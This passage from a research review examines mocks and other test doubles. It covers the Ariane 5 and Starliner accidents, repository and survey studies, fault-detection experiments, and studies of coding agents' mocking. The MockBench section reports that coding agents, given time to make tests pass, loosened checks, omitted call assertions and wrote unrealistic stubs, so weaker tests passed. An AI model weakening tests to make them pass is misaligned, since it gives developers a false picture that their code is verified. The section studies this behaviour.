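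Google's experience is therefore evidence about what happens when a large company gives everyone a mocking framework, which is the situation most companies are choosing a policy for. It is poorer evidence about how well mocks work for programmers who follow the rules. Searls similarly thinks that few users of mocking libraries know how to use mocks well.

### Ariane 5: the right flight without the real unit

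These programmers all describe their own experience, and none gives a dated failure that outsiders investigated. Accident inquiries provide such cases, including two about spacecraft whose engineers had tested with a double in place of an important component.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends them to the main computer. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one in reserve.

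The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart the countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment. The function served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

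One line of that function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number didn't fit. The conversion raised an error, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any error. The reserve unit had just shut down for the same reason. The active unit's last message contained diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket tore apart.

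Before the launch, engineers had run many complete simulated flights on the ground. These were closed-loop simulations, in which the main computer's steering changed the simulated flight and the changed flight produced the next sensor readings. Many of the components were real, but specially written software modules replaced the two inertial units. Engineers included the real units only in tests of electrical connections and basic communication.

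The project had originally decided to include them, by feeding them artificial sensor signals. In 1992 it reversed the decision, for four reasons:

- The supplier's own tests should already have qualified the units.
- The artificial signals wouldn't be precise enough to test the navigation software.
- Engineers could make a model fail in chosen ways, but not a real unit.
- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which made them hard to connect.

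The third reason is also the usual argument for a stub that raises errors on purpose. The board found all four reasons technically valid but thought the project should have accepted less precision to test the system as a whole.

The first reason rested on a false assumption. The supplier had tested the unit rigorously against heat, vibration and similar conditions, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The flight simulations included the trajectory but not the real unit, so neither they nor the supplier's tests combined the two. The board accepted that a simulator sometimes has to replace a component, but only after a careful check that earlier tests have fully covered what the simulator leaves out.

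The board says that the failure "would have been exposed" if the supplier had tested the unit with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation. It is more cautious about the full flight simulations, saying that the failure "could have been detected" if they had included the unit. Both statements are well supported. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory from the actual flight and reproduced the chain of events. This suggests that the real software with the right trajectory would have been enough to reveal the fault, even without the physical unit.

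The error that caused the accident came from an earlier judgement, but the use of simulated units removed one of the two main opportunities to prevent the accident. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the unit's computer, and left the other three unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Reviewers also failed to notice that the tests were inadequate.

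Furniss, a journalist who reported on the aftermath, gives a harsher explanation from the project manager of Cluster, the four science satellites worth more than $500 million that were lost with the rocket. The manager said the programme's management had refused to approve a system test when it chose the Ariane 4 equipment. He had good reason to be angry, and the board's more detailed account of the 1992 decision is a better guide to why the units were missing. The board's second recommendation was to run complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

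The modules in the Ariane simulations were far more elaborate than stubs and closer to what programmers call fakes. A team that replaces its stubs with fakes, as Google advises, can still have this problem if a fake omits the behaviour that matters.

### Starliner: an emulator from an older program

Boeing's Starliner capsule had two serious software faults on its first orbital test flight, an uncrewed mission launched on 20 December 2019. Only one of the faults involved a test double.

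A clock error spoiled Starliner's mission. The capsule read the time from its rocket too early in the countdown, so its clock was 11 hours off and it missed the engine burn that should have put it in orbit. Boeing and the rocket maker had tested the capsule's software together, but Boeing had split the mission into parts, and the launch test ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. That integration test included the right components but stopped before the burn, where the error would have shown up.

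The other fault concerned the service module, the section that carries many of the thrusters. It separates from the crew capsule before re-entry and has to steer itself clear. The software needs one map of which valve controls which thruster while the two sections are joined, and another after they separate. According to SpaceNews, John Mulholland, who managed the program at Boeing, said at a February 2020 briefing that the documents for the propulsion controller included only the first map. Another team was using the controller for an engine test, so engineers tested the software with an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, and no one noticed that the second map was missing.

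NASASpaceflight (2020), reporting on the same briefing, adds that the emulator came from other Boeing programs and that nobody had updated it with Starliner's thruster map. The clock failure prompted engineers to check the software for other phases of the flight. While the capsule was still in orbit, they repeated the test on the ground with the correct hardware, and the fault appeared. They sent up corrected software about three hours before landing.

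This is unusually direct evidence, because the test with the emulator missed the fault and the test with the real hardware revealed it. It is not quite a controlled comparison, because the engineers were already searching for faults when they ran the second test. According to Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*, they found the error while reading the code. If so, the repeated test may only have confirmed it.

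The official statements are less specific. NASA said that Boeing would improve its testing with emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues", but it didn't connect this with the service module. Boeing (2020) acknowledged the mapping error in a written statement about the investigation but didn't mention an emulator. The evidence for the emulator's role in this fault therefore comes mainly from Mulholland's briefing. He was describing his own company's mistake, and two news outlets understood him the same way, so there is little reason to doubt it.

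The severity of the fault is less certain. Boeing said the consequences of leaving it in place were unclear. Aviation Week reports that Paul Hill, a former NASA flight director on the agency's safety panel, told the panel's February meeting that the fault had "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure".

The joint investigation by NASA and Boeing finished in July 2020 with 80 recommendations. Burghardt (2020), in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, counts 21 about testing and simulation, including a complete end-to-end test before every flight. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* notes that NASA also wanted Boeing to address any "simulation or emulation gaps". The other recommendations covered areas such as requirements, reviews and the software itself, so a better emulator would have addressed only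 one of many weaknesses. NASA's program manager added that the agency had supervised Boeing too little, perhaps because it was paying closer attention to SpaceX, whose methods were less familiar.

### How far to trust these accounts

Ordinary software companies publish much less about their failures than space agencies do. Fackler and Manista said that their product broke after the tests passed, but Batchelder's summary gives no date, duration or damage for any of those failures. Speedscale, which sells tools for recording and replaying network traffic, describes a case in more detail, though it involves a software bug rather than an outage caused by a mock. Its program had been attaching some new users to the wrong customer account. One version of a database query passed review and the test suite, but it applied a filter to the wrong table. An engineer replayed a recorded signup against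 recorded database responses and found that the new query would make some signups fail with an error.

The engineer said that nobody had written the recorded data by hand, "which is why it disagreed with my assumptions". This sums up the argument against hand-written doubles, but it is also a sales argument for the company's product.

These accounts are a selected sample. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages*, most outages at most technology companies never lead to a public report. Successes are even less visible, because nobody opens an inquiry when a simulator catches a fault before launch. Boeing's audit after the flight found several gaps in the testing of about a million lines of code, but by late February 2020 it had found no further software faults behind them. Accident reports describe the gaps that caused harm, but most gaps may be harmless.

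Accident inquiries also lack a comparison group. Suppose that 80% of software projects use test doubles and that doubles have no effect on how often programs fail. About 80% of failures would then come from projects that use doubles, and an investigator who looked only at failures could easily blame the doubles. Google's account has a similar weakness, since it compares the company's tests before and after a change in the preferred style of testing. Its engineers gained experience and better tools over the same years, and Trenk and Bly don't report how many bugs either kind of test found.

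Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. Asked about the missing end-to-end test, Mulholland said it was "very easy to see what we should have done" once an error had turned up (Weitering, 2020, *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*). A simulated run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and his team had considered many shorter tests adequate. NASA was more critical, saying in a statement quoted by Quartz that Boeing's tests had missed the defects "despite their detectability" and that the company's processes had offered numerous chances to find them.

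Repeating the failed test is the best protection against hindsight bias, and engineers did this in both spacecraft cases. The repeats show that the real software or hardware could expose the fault under the right conditions, but not that engineers who didn't yet know about the fault would have chosen those conditions. On Ariane 5, someone would have had to connect the real unit, use the new trajectory and keep the alignment function running after lift-off, when the project team believed the unit had already passed its tests.

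## Surveys and repository studies of mocking

Researchers have studied how programmers use test doubles in ordinary projects by counting doubles in published code, surveying developers and examining the questions programmers ask online. Accident reports, by contrast, cover only projects that failed. Most of the researchers use "mock" in its broad sense, to mean any test double.

### Four Java systems and 105 developers

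Spadini, Aniche and colleagues extended their 2017 conference paper in *Mock objects for testing java systems* (2018). They studied three open-source systems (Spring, Sonarqube and VRaptor) and one company's online-learning site, Alura. All four routinely use the Mockito library, so they aren't typical. An earlier count that Spadini and colleagues cite found mocking frameworks in only 23% of more than 5,000 open-source projects.

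Even in these four systems, most tests used real objects. About a quarter of the test classes (1,122 of 4,419) contained a mock, and only 7% of the 38,313 dependencies in the tests were mocks.

Two of the researchers then read the code behind a sample of 2,178 dependencies and sorted them by purpose. Programmers mocked web services and databases most often, and almost never mocked Java's own libraries, such as lists and dates. Classes that hold a system's business rules fell in between, with 36% mocked.

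The order of these categories is more reliable than the percentages. The researchers sampled mocked and unmocked dependencies separately, so mocks made up 39% of the sample. Each mocked dependency in the sample represents about 3 in the full set, and each unmocked one about 27. Of every 100 business-rule classes sampled, the 36 mocked ones therefore represent about 110 and the 64 unmocked ones about 1,700. This rough correction lowers the mocked share of business-rule classes from 36% to about 6%.

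The researchers also interviewed the lead developers of Spring, VRaptor and Alura, and surveyed 105 developers, recruited mainly through Twitter, mailing lists and their own contacts. Of those surveyed, 82% said they always or almost always mock web services, and 71% said the same of databases. Speed seemed to matter less than textbooks suggest, since half said they never or almost never mock slow classes.

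Developers' stated reasons for mocking may not match their practice. The lead developers said they mock classes that are complex or depend on many others, but the researchers' measurements showed that mocked classes were mostly no more complex than the rest. The exception was among the most heavily tested classes, where the mocked ones were somewhat longer and more complex. Either the developers misjudge their own habits or the measurements don't capture what makes a class hard to use in a test.

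Programmers often mock a class in one test and use the real class in another, which is the most useful finding for judging over-mocking. Of the 938 classes mocked in at least one test, 650 were also used unmocked in another. In Sonarqube, for example, four test classes use a class that reads issue changes from the database. Two mock it while testing other code. The other two use the real class with a real database, one to test the class itself and one to test a web service that depends on it.

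The lead developers said they did this on purpose. Spring's lead developer doesn't mock the database when testing database code, because "then we wouldn't know if it actually works". Freeman and Searls recommend this combination, which lets a test suite contain many mocks and still test the real connections. The figures don't measure how often programmers leave out the real test, because some of the other 288 classes are probably interfaces, whose real implementations have different names and may have their own tests.

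### Keeping a mock up to date

Sixty-one people answered the survey's final, open question about the difficulties of mocking. One recurring difficulty was keeping a mock's behaviour compatible with the original class, especially when that class changes often. A respondent wrote, "You are always guessing that what you mock will work". Alura's lead developer tried to use few mocks and could not remember ever finding a bug with one. Spadini and colleagues don't report how many people named each difficulty, so we can't tell how common the worry about inaccurate mocks is.

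The extended study also traced the history of 2,592 test classes that had used mocks at some point. In 83% of them, the mocks were there from the first version. Only 13% later dropped their mocks, and in most of the 20 such cases that the researchers inspected, developers had replaced the mock with the real class. Programmers therefore seem to decide whether to mock when they first write a test, and they seldom reconsider. (The 83% says nothing about their reasons, although Ning and colleagues cite it as the share of tests that use mocks because the real dependency is unavailable or difficult to use.)

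Mocks that stay in place still need maintenance. The researchers examined 336 changes to lines of mocking code and found that changes in the production code had forced 172 of them, or 51%. In 113 of these, the mocked class's interface had changed, for instance because a method was renamed or an argument added, and in the other 59 its internal workings had changed. The remaining 164 changes were improvements to the tests themselves.

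This is good evidence that mocks take effort to maintain, but it can't show how often they drift, because the researchers looked only at mocks that somebody had changed. In Java, a test that calls a missing method won't compile, so renaming a method forces a programmer to fix the mock. But the test still compiles after a switch from dollars to cents, so the project's history may contain no correction for a researcher to find.

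Duplicated set-up code makes it more work to update mocks when the real class changes, which was the problem at Google Code. In *Mock Clones in the Wild*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 698 instances of repeated mock set-up code in six Java projects. Existing tools for finding copied code often missed them because programmers had scattered or reordered the lines. The researchers removed 60% of the duplicates by hand without changing how the tests behaved.

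### What programmers ask about mocks

Ahmed, Opu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking*, collected 25,302 Stack Overflow questions posted between August 2008 and August 2024. Each question had at least one of 18 tags, such as "mocking" or the name of a mocking library. The researchers removed the code from each post and used an algorithm to group words that tend to occur together into topics. They settled on 30 topics and chose a name for each by reading its most typical posts.

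Most of the topics concern how to make a mock work. The two largest are mocking parts of Python programs (6% of questions) and mocking JavaScript modules (5%). Others deal with setting return values, matching arguments and resolving conflicts between library versions. A language model classed about 70% of the questions as asking how to do something. Its labels matched the researchers' on 89% of the 500 posts they labelled.

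Ahmed and colleagues measured difficulty by counting questions with no accepted answer, meaning no answer that the asker had marked as solving the problem.

| Topic | Questions without an accepted answer | Median wait for an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP requests and responses | 59% | 6 hours |
| JavaScript modules and components | 59% | 7 hours |
| Web services and their interfaces | 56% | 5 hours |
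| Choosing a framework | 33% | 1 hour |
| All mocking questions | 45% | 1.3 hours |

HTTP is the system of messages that programs use to communicate with web services, so the dependencies that developers say they mock most often are also among the hardest to get help with. Mocking as a whole isn't unusually difficult by this measure, since the share of questions without an accepted answer is 60% for big data and 68% for chatbots. The measure is rough because some people never mark an answer as accepted, even when it helps them.

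Only 4% of the Stack Overflow questions fall under the topic of when to use or avoid mocks. This figure doesn't measure how often programmers choose badly, because people post when something visibly fails, such as a mock that raises an error or a test that won't run. A permissive double causes no error message, so the programmer who wrote it has no failure to ask about.

### Do coding agents use more mocks?

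In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) compared how coding agents and everyone else use mocks in tests. They examined 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. They chose active repositories that contained settings or instruction files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor.

The researchers classified the commits in three steps:

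1. An agent commit names a coding agent as its author or co-author. There were 48,563.
2. A test commit adds or changes a test file, which they recognised from its name or folder. There were 169,361.
3. A mock commit is a test commit that introduces a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy", or one of a few Python commands for replacing code during a test. There were 44,900.

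They checked 500 agent commits by hand and found every one correctly labelled. For mock commits, 94 of 100 were correct. These checks don't reveal what the method missed. If a developer uses an agent and commits the result under their own name, the commit counts as human work. The search for mocks also depends on what programmers call things, as two lines from a test of the payment program would show:

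```python
fake_card = Card(expired=False)
card_service = InMemoryCardService()
```

The method would count `fake_card`, although it could be an ordinary card object with made-up details. It would miss `InMemoryCardService`, which is a fake.

Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Of the agents' 11,035 test commits, 3,934 (36%) added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 36% and 26% as percentages of all commits. The correct figures are about 8% for agents and 3% for others. The share of agent test commits that added mocks was similar in Python (37%) and in JavaScript and TypeScript (35%), and ranged only from 34% to 37% across Claude, Copilot and Cursor.

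The ten-point gap comes from pooling thousands of commits from very different projects. If agents do more of their work in projects that mock heavily, the overall figures will differ even if agents and people mock equally often within each project. Hora and Robbes therefore also compared the two groups within the same repositories. The last two rows of the table give medians across repositories, and the second row comes from dividing the paper's counts.

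| Test commits that add mocks | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All repositories | 36% | 26% |
| Repositories created in 2025 | 34% | 29% |
| Repositories with 10–49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |
| Repositories with 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% |

In the 282 repositories with little agent activity, the difference was statistically significant but negligible, with a Cliff's delta of 0.002. This measure is 0 when neither group tends to have higher values and 1 when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. Agents in these repositories had typically made only five test commits, so one commit could greatly change a repository's percentage.

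In the 179 repositories with more agent activity, Cliff's delta was 0.252, which counts as a small effect. A randomly chosen agent percentage from these repositories would be higher than a randomly chosen non-agent percentage about 63% of the time, ignoring ties.

Even this difference doesn't necessarily mean that agents mock more per test. Spadini and colleagues found that mocks are usually added with new tests, so a group that writes more new tests will make more mock commits even if it mocks at the same rate per test. Agents do seem to write more new tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a project) in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often and modified existing tests less often.

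Milanese and colleagues also compared individual new tests of the same length and found no clear difference in how often they created mocks. The odds of creating mocks in agents' tests were 0.85 times those in other tests, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.19, so agents may mock considerably less or somewhat more. The measure leaves out mocks declared once for a whole test class, which is one of the two usual ways to create them in Mockito. So the result doesn't refute Hora and Robbes, who studied other languages, but it's a good reason not to read their 36% as a rate per test.

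### Which kinds of double agents use

Hora and Robbes also examined the 496 repositories where agents had added mocks, counting those in which each group had used each kind of double at least once.

| Word in the double's name | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Mock | 95% | 91% |
| Spy | 33% | 51% |
| Fake | 32% | 57% |
| Dummy | 19% | 40% |

Both groups also used stubs relatively rarely. The researchers conclude that agents use a narrower range of doubles, and they suggest that developers explain the purpose of each kind in their instructions to agents. If agents do write fewer fakes, that would matter because Trenk and Bly prefer them.

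The evidence for a narrower range is weak, however, because the two groups had unequal chances to use each kind. In repositories with little agent activity, agents had typically made one mock commit and non-agents had made twelve. Suppose each mock commit from either group had a 10% chance of including a fake. A set of twelve would then have a 72% chance of including at least one, so agents would appear to avoid fakes even though both groups had the same preference.

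The categories also depend on names. An object called `mockCardService` could be a stub, a spy or a fake in Meszaros's sense, so the 95% may reflect what agents call their doubles more than what the doubles do.

### Why a count can't settle whether tests are over-mocked

Hora and Robbes ask in their title whether agents generate over-mocked tests, but they conclude only that heavier mocking "may reflect" overuse. To answer the question, researchers would need a standard for how much mocking is right. The rate for other commits isn't such a standard, because people might mock too much or too little themselves.

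The right amount of mocking also varies between projects. In Home Assistant, a program that connects household devices and online services, 61 of the agents' 87 test commits (70%) added mocks. That is about twice the average, but all 61 may have followed the project's instructions, which tell agents to mock outside services and use realistic data. Browser Use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser, instructs coding agents to "Never mock anything in tests" except the language model. Agents made only five mock commits there, but two of them apparently had nothing to do with a language model and so broke the rule.

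Most projects give agents less guidance on mocking. When the researchers searched GitHub in October 2025, 102,000 of the 112,000 instruction files for Claude mentioned tests, but only about 13,000 mentioned mocks.

Even a perfect count would not show whether each double behaves like the real service, which matters most. If one commit adds a mock that expects dollars and another adds one that expects cents, each commit counts once, although at most one of the mocks can match the real card service. None of these studies compared a project's doubles with the services they replaced, or recorded whether a fault had got past them.

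## Experiments on the faults that mocked tests catch and miss

Researchers have run different kinds of tests on faulty programs and compared which faults each kind detects. The results are more favorable to mocks than the case reports are. However, most of these experiments leave out the fault that makes doubles risky, in which the code and the double share a wrong assumption.

### A ticket-booking system tested at two levels

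Researchers built TrainTicket, a system for booking imaginary train journeys, for experiments on microservices. Microservices are small programs that each do one job and send each other requests over a network. TrainTicket's 41 microservices handle prices, seats, payments and so on. For *Benchmarking Component and Integration Testing in Microservices*, Gregor, Skalski and Pretschner (2025) had 15 computer science students test the system for three months, in four teams.

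The students first wrote component tests of single services, with doubles ("mocks" in the paper) for all the others, and then integration tests. Gregor and colleagues merged the teams' tests into one component suite and one integration suite. They found 51 faults, counting the same mistake in two services as two faults.

| | Component tests | Integration tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the merged suite | 1,365 | 210 |
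| Services tested | 37 | 19 |
| Faults found | 41 | 15 |
| Faults that the other suite missed | 36 | 10 |
| Faults found per 100 tests | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The mocked tests found 41 of the 51 faults, including some serious ones. In one case, anyone could open a page meant for administrators by adding a slash to the end of its address. The mistake was entirely in one service's security settings, so replacing the neighbouring services with doubles did not hide it. Most of the 51 faults were also internal to one service.

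Other faults occurred at the boundaries between services. In one, a service requested a price using an address that contained an empty value. The address matched nothing that the price service offers, so the real service returned a "not found" error. A double that returns a price for any request would hide this fault. In another, two services had time limits too short for the services they called. A double usually responds at once, so a component test would not reach the limit.

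Gregor and colleagues classified ten of the 51 faults as concerning the connections between services. Four were mistakes in access control, like the one involving the administrators' page, and the component tests found all four. The other six were badly formed requests and time limits that were too short, and only the integration tests found them. This result is expected from how test doubles work, but six faults in one system are a small sample, and three of the six were the same mistake with empty values.

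The remaining four faults that only integration tests found were ordinary mistakes inside a service. In one case, a service added two decimal numbers and then ignored the result. A component test could have caught this if someone had written the right one, so which faults each suite caught depends partly on which tests the students thought to write.

### Why the rates per test are hard to compare

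Integration tests found more than twice as many faults per test as component tests. Much of that advantage comes from how Gregor and colleagues assembled the suites. They removed redundant tests and copied some common ones, such as a test that sends a badly formatted request, to every service they suited. Only the component suite contained tests of bad formatting, and those tests found no fault that the others missed, so they increased the number of component tests without increasing the number of faults found.

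Before the merger, the four teams had written 3,581 component tests and 1,024 integration tests. Dividing the same faults by these totals gives 1.1 faults per 100 component tests and 1.5 per 100 integration tests. This gap is much smaller, and the advantage could easily vanish if each integration test takes more effort to write and run.

By the time the students began integration testing, they knew about many of the faults and had little reason to write a second test for one they had already reported. Integration tests might therefore have caught some of the 36 faults that only component tests found. The integration suite also covered only about half as many services as the component suite.

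TrainTicket has no official specification, so the students wrote one from its code, documentation and function names. Gregor and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have specified some wrong behaviour as correct, which would weaken both suites. But the students could read the code of every service they replaced. The online shop's programmer can't read the card company's code, so doubles of outside services may well be less accurate than the ones in this experiment.

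It is hard to tell how using students affected the result. They had good grades and some training in testing, but they didn't know the system, and professional developers might have written better tests at either level. The faults may also be unusual, because TrainTicket has no real users to report them. Its developers had left 33 of the 51 faults untouched in a later version. They had deliberately fixed three of the ten that only integration tests found and six of the 36 that only component tests found. These numbers are too small to show that faults at the boundaries are more serious, but a simple count gives a harmless slip the same weight as a broken connection.

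The experiment is good evidence that mocked tests are useful. It also supports Searls's and Freeman's position that teams need integration tests too, since the component suite alone would have missed a fifth of the known faults.

### Faults that only a check on calls reveals

The best experimental case for mocks is in *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (Zhu, Terragni and colleagues, 2025). A mock assertion checks the calls made to a mock. The researchers collected 4,652 tests that use doubles from 11 large Java projects, including Hadoop, Kafka and Spring Boot.

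Developers in these projects use call checks often but selectively. At least one check appears in 41% of the tests, but the checks cover only 9% of the calls the code makes to doubles. The researchers compared a sample of the methods that developers check with a sample of those they don't. Methods that use files, networks, databases or other outside resources made up 46% of the checked sample and 9% of the unchecked one. Methods that only read a value made up 14% of the checked sample and 75% of the unchecked one. This is close to the advice from both Freeman and Google to check the calls that change something.

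To measure what the checks achieve, Zhu and colleagues used mutation testing. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the code under test, such as reversing a condition or deleting a call, and then runs the tests. If a test fails, it has detected the artificial fault. The researchers took 240 tests that contain both call checks and ordinary checks on results, and ran each test in four versions:

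- with all its checks
- with only the call checks
- with only the result checks
- with no checks, so that it fails only if the program crashes

The four versions run the same code with the same inputs, so any difference in the faults they detect must come from the checks. The tests reached 8,579 artificial faults. Some counts below are differences between the paper's totals.

| What revealed the fault | Faults |
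|---|---|
| A crash, without any check | 2,515 |
| Result checks only | 904 |
| Call checks only | 782 |
| Either kind of check | 775 |
| Nothing | 3,603 |

Leaving aside the crashes, the checks detected 2,461 faults. Without the call checks, the tests would have missed 782 of those, or 32%.

The payment program shows how this happens. Suppose a fault makes it charge nothing:

```python
return self.card_service.charge(card, 0)
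```

If the double approves every charge, `make_payment` still returns `True` and a result check passes. A call check for 500 fails because the double received 0. Zhu and colleagues give an example with the same structure from Hadoop, part of which sends the reason for a failed login to the user's browser. An artificial fault reversed a condition, so the program sent "Authentication required" instead of "AUTH FAILED". The result checks passed because they covered only the login cookie, which was still correct. The call check failed because it compared the message.

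Nearly all the faults in this group resemble these two. Zhu and colleagues examined 258 of the 782 by hand. In 95% of them, the failed check concerned a call that used an outside resource, changed another object's state or notified another part of the program of an event. Such calls often don't affect the value that the code returns.

The double stayed the same in all four versions of each test, so the experiment compares two ways of checking a program that uses a double. It doesn't compare mocks with fakes or real services, so its results don't justify preferring mocks to fakes. A test with the payment fake would also detect the zero charge, because the card would still have its full credit afterwards. The experiment shows that a test should check a program's effects as well as its answers, whether through a call check or through the state of a fake.

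The experiment also couldn't include faults that come from wrong assumptions about the real service, because the tool changed only the code under test and counted the original code as correct. If a project's code and mocks both used dollars where the real service expects cents, the experiment would have counted a change from dollars to cents as a fault and credited the mock with catching it. Zhu and colleagues add that artificial faults may not resemble the ones programmers make, and that a study with real faults has yet to be done.

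### False alarms from checking every call

Mutation testing has another bias in favour of call checks, because it counts the changes a test detects but not its false alarms. A tool that checked every call to every double would probably score very well, but its tests would fail whenever a programmer tidied the code.

In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015) applied three test generators to 357 real faults in Java programs. One of them, AgitarOne, writes tests that check every call the code makes to a double. Zhu and colleagues report that 31% of AgitarOne's tests in that study raised false alarms because of this "aggressive mocking". They make the same criticism of a later tool that builds mocks from recordings of live programs.

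A false-alarm rate of 31% would make a test suite very hard to use. In a suite of 1,000 tests, about 310 would raise false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

The figure describes one tool more than ten years ago and is weak evidence about hand-written mocks. AgitarOne checked everything, whereas the developers in Zhu and colleagues' projects checked 9% of calls, mostly those with important effects. Neither study measured how often those hand-written checks raise false alarms, so we can't weigh false alarms against the 782 extra faults. The two results are consistent if the benefit of call checks comes mainly from a small share of calls and most of the upkeep comes from the rest. That is plausible, but testing it would require counting detected faults and false alarms for the same checks.

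### MockBench: restoring missing doubles

Coding agents now add mocks in about a third of the commits in which they change tests. MockBench, the source of Ning and colleagues' examples of agents that loosened checks, measures how well models and agents write mocks. It has 165 tasks from real projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. For each task, the researchers took a working set of tests, called the reference, and removed its doubles, stubbed answers and call checks. A model or agent then had to replace them.

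The researchers tested six language models, the newest of them from May 2026, and three coding agents. The models had one attempt at each task, while the agents could run the tests, read the error messages and try again for up to five minutes. All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro, even Claude Code, which normally runs on Anthropic's models. The agents' results are therefore best compared with those of DeepSeek working without an agent.

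MockBench measures three things:

**Execution** is the share of test cases that pass once the new doubles are in place. The tests run on the original, correct program, so they should all pass.

**Fidelity** is how closely the new doubles match the ones in the reference. A script breaks each stubbed answer into five parts. For the payment program, these might be the card service, the method `charge`, the arguments `(card, 500)`, the fact that it returns a value rather than raising an error, and the value `True`. A stub counts as a match only if all five parts agree. The score combines precision, the share of the new stubs that match, with recall, the share of the reference's stubs that the model reproduced. If the reference has four stubs and a model writes five, three of which match, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4:

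```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75)
   ≈ 0.67
```

**Fault detection** is the share of artificial faults in the calls to doubles that a model's own tests catch. A fault might repeat a call, omit one, add a forbidden one, pass a wrong argument or swap the order of two calls. The researchers kept only the faults that the reference's call checks catch and its result checks miss, so the reference scores 100% by design.

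The table gives averages for the six models and the three agents. The last row comes from averaging the paper's individual scores.

| | Models, Java | Agents, Java | Models, Python | Agents, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 56% | 81% | 87% | 86% |
| Fidelity: choice of what to replace | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Fidelity: stubs | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Fidelity: call checks | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
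| Fault detection | 74% | 65% | 89% | 81% |

The agents were much better than the models at making Java tests run. DeepSeek alone got 44% of the Java test cases to pass, and the three agents that used it got between 71% and 89%. Almost all of the agents' remaining failures were due to running out of time. However, the agents averaged lower than the models on fault detection in both languages.

The Java comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Ning and colleagues measured fault detection only for tests that passed. DeepSeek on its own passed fewer than half of the Java test cases, probably the easier ones, while the agents' score includes harder tasks that it never completed. This matters much less in Python, where DeepSeek on its own passed 87% of the test cases and the agents passed between 79% and 96%. In Python, DeepSeek on its own caught 97.5% of the artificial faults, while the three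 agents caught between 70% and 90%. The Python results are therefore better evidence that repeated attempts to make a test pass can weaken it.

### Why a test can run with the wrong stubs

A test passes if the program finishes and every check succeeds, and many different stubs can satisfy those conditions. One MockBench task comes from TqSdk, a Python library for financial trading. The reference stub returns a series of specific numbers with some gaps. An agent wrote a stub that returns a series of ones. The test checks only that the result has the right length, so it passes with either stub, but with the agent's stub the code never processes a gap.

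Stubbed values were the hardest part for both models and agents to reproduce, because the code under test doesn't show what the dependency would return. A model can copy the method's name and arguments, which usually appear in that code. Error messages typically report that something was missing or that a check failed, without giving the value the stub should have returned.

A smaller experiment shows most clearly that tests can pass even when the stubbed values don't match the originals. Ning and colleagues removed only the stubs from the Java tests and left the doubles and the call checks in place. All three agents then got every test to pass, but their F1 scores for the stubbed values were only 0.50 to 0.64.

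More time helped the agents pass tests but didn't make their stubs more realistic. With one minute per task, they got about 10% of the Java test cases and 6% of the Python ones to pass, and with ten minutes, more than 90% in both languages. Between five minutes and ten, the fidelity of their stubs fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.62 in Java and from 0.49 to 0.47 in Python. The agents got a clear signal when a test failed but none when a stub was unrealistic, so they used the extra time to fix failures.

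Call checks were also worse for the same reason. The agents' most common mistakes were in the call checks, which they often left out, whereas DeepSeek's most common mistakes when it worked alone were in the stubs. In a test of Crawl4AI, a program that collects web pages, the reference requires a series of commands in an exact order, but an agent's version accepted them in any order.

### What "fidelity" means in MockBench

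Fidelity in MockBench means agreement with the reference tests, not with the real dependency. If a reference stub is wrong about the real service, a model scores highest by repeating the mistake. A stub can also differ from the reference and still be realistic, for instance by returning another value the real service could give.

Some of MockBench's errors would count as good practice under other rules. In a test of Apollo, a system for managing program settings, the reference replaces a settings object with a mock. One model instead created a real settings object with the right values, which Ning and colleagues classify as an error because it doesn't reproduce the mock. Trenk and Bly would probably approve, since they prefer the real object when it is quick and predictable.

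The reference tests are also stricter than those the projects' developers wrote. Ning and colleagues wrote the Python tests themselves and added checks to most of the Java ones. Only 30 of the 59 original Java test suites contained call checks. All 59 now do, and the number of Java call checks rose from 61 to 126. An agent that leaves out a call check may therefore be doing what the original developer did.

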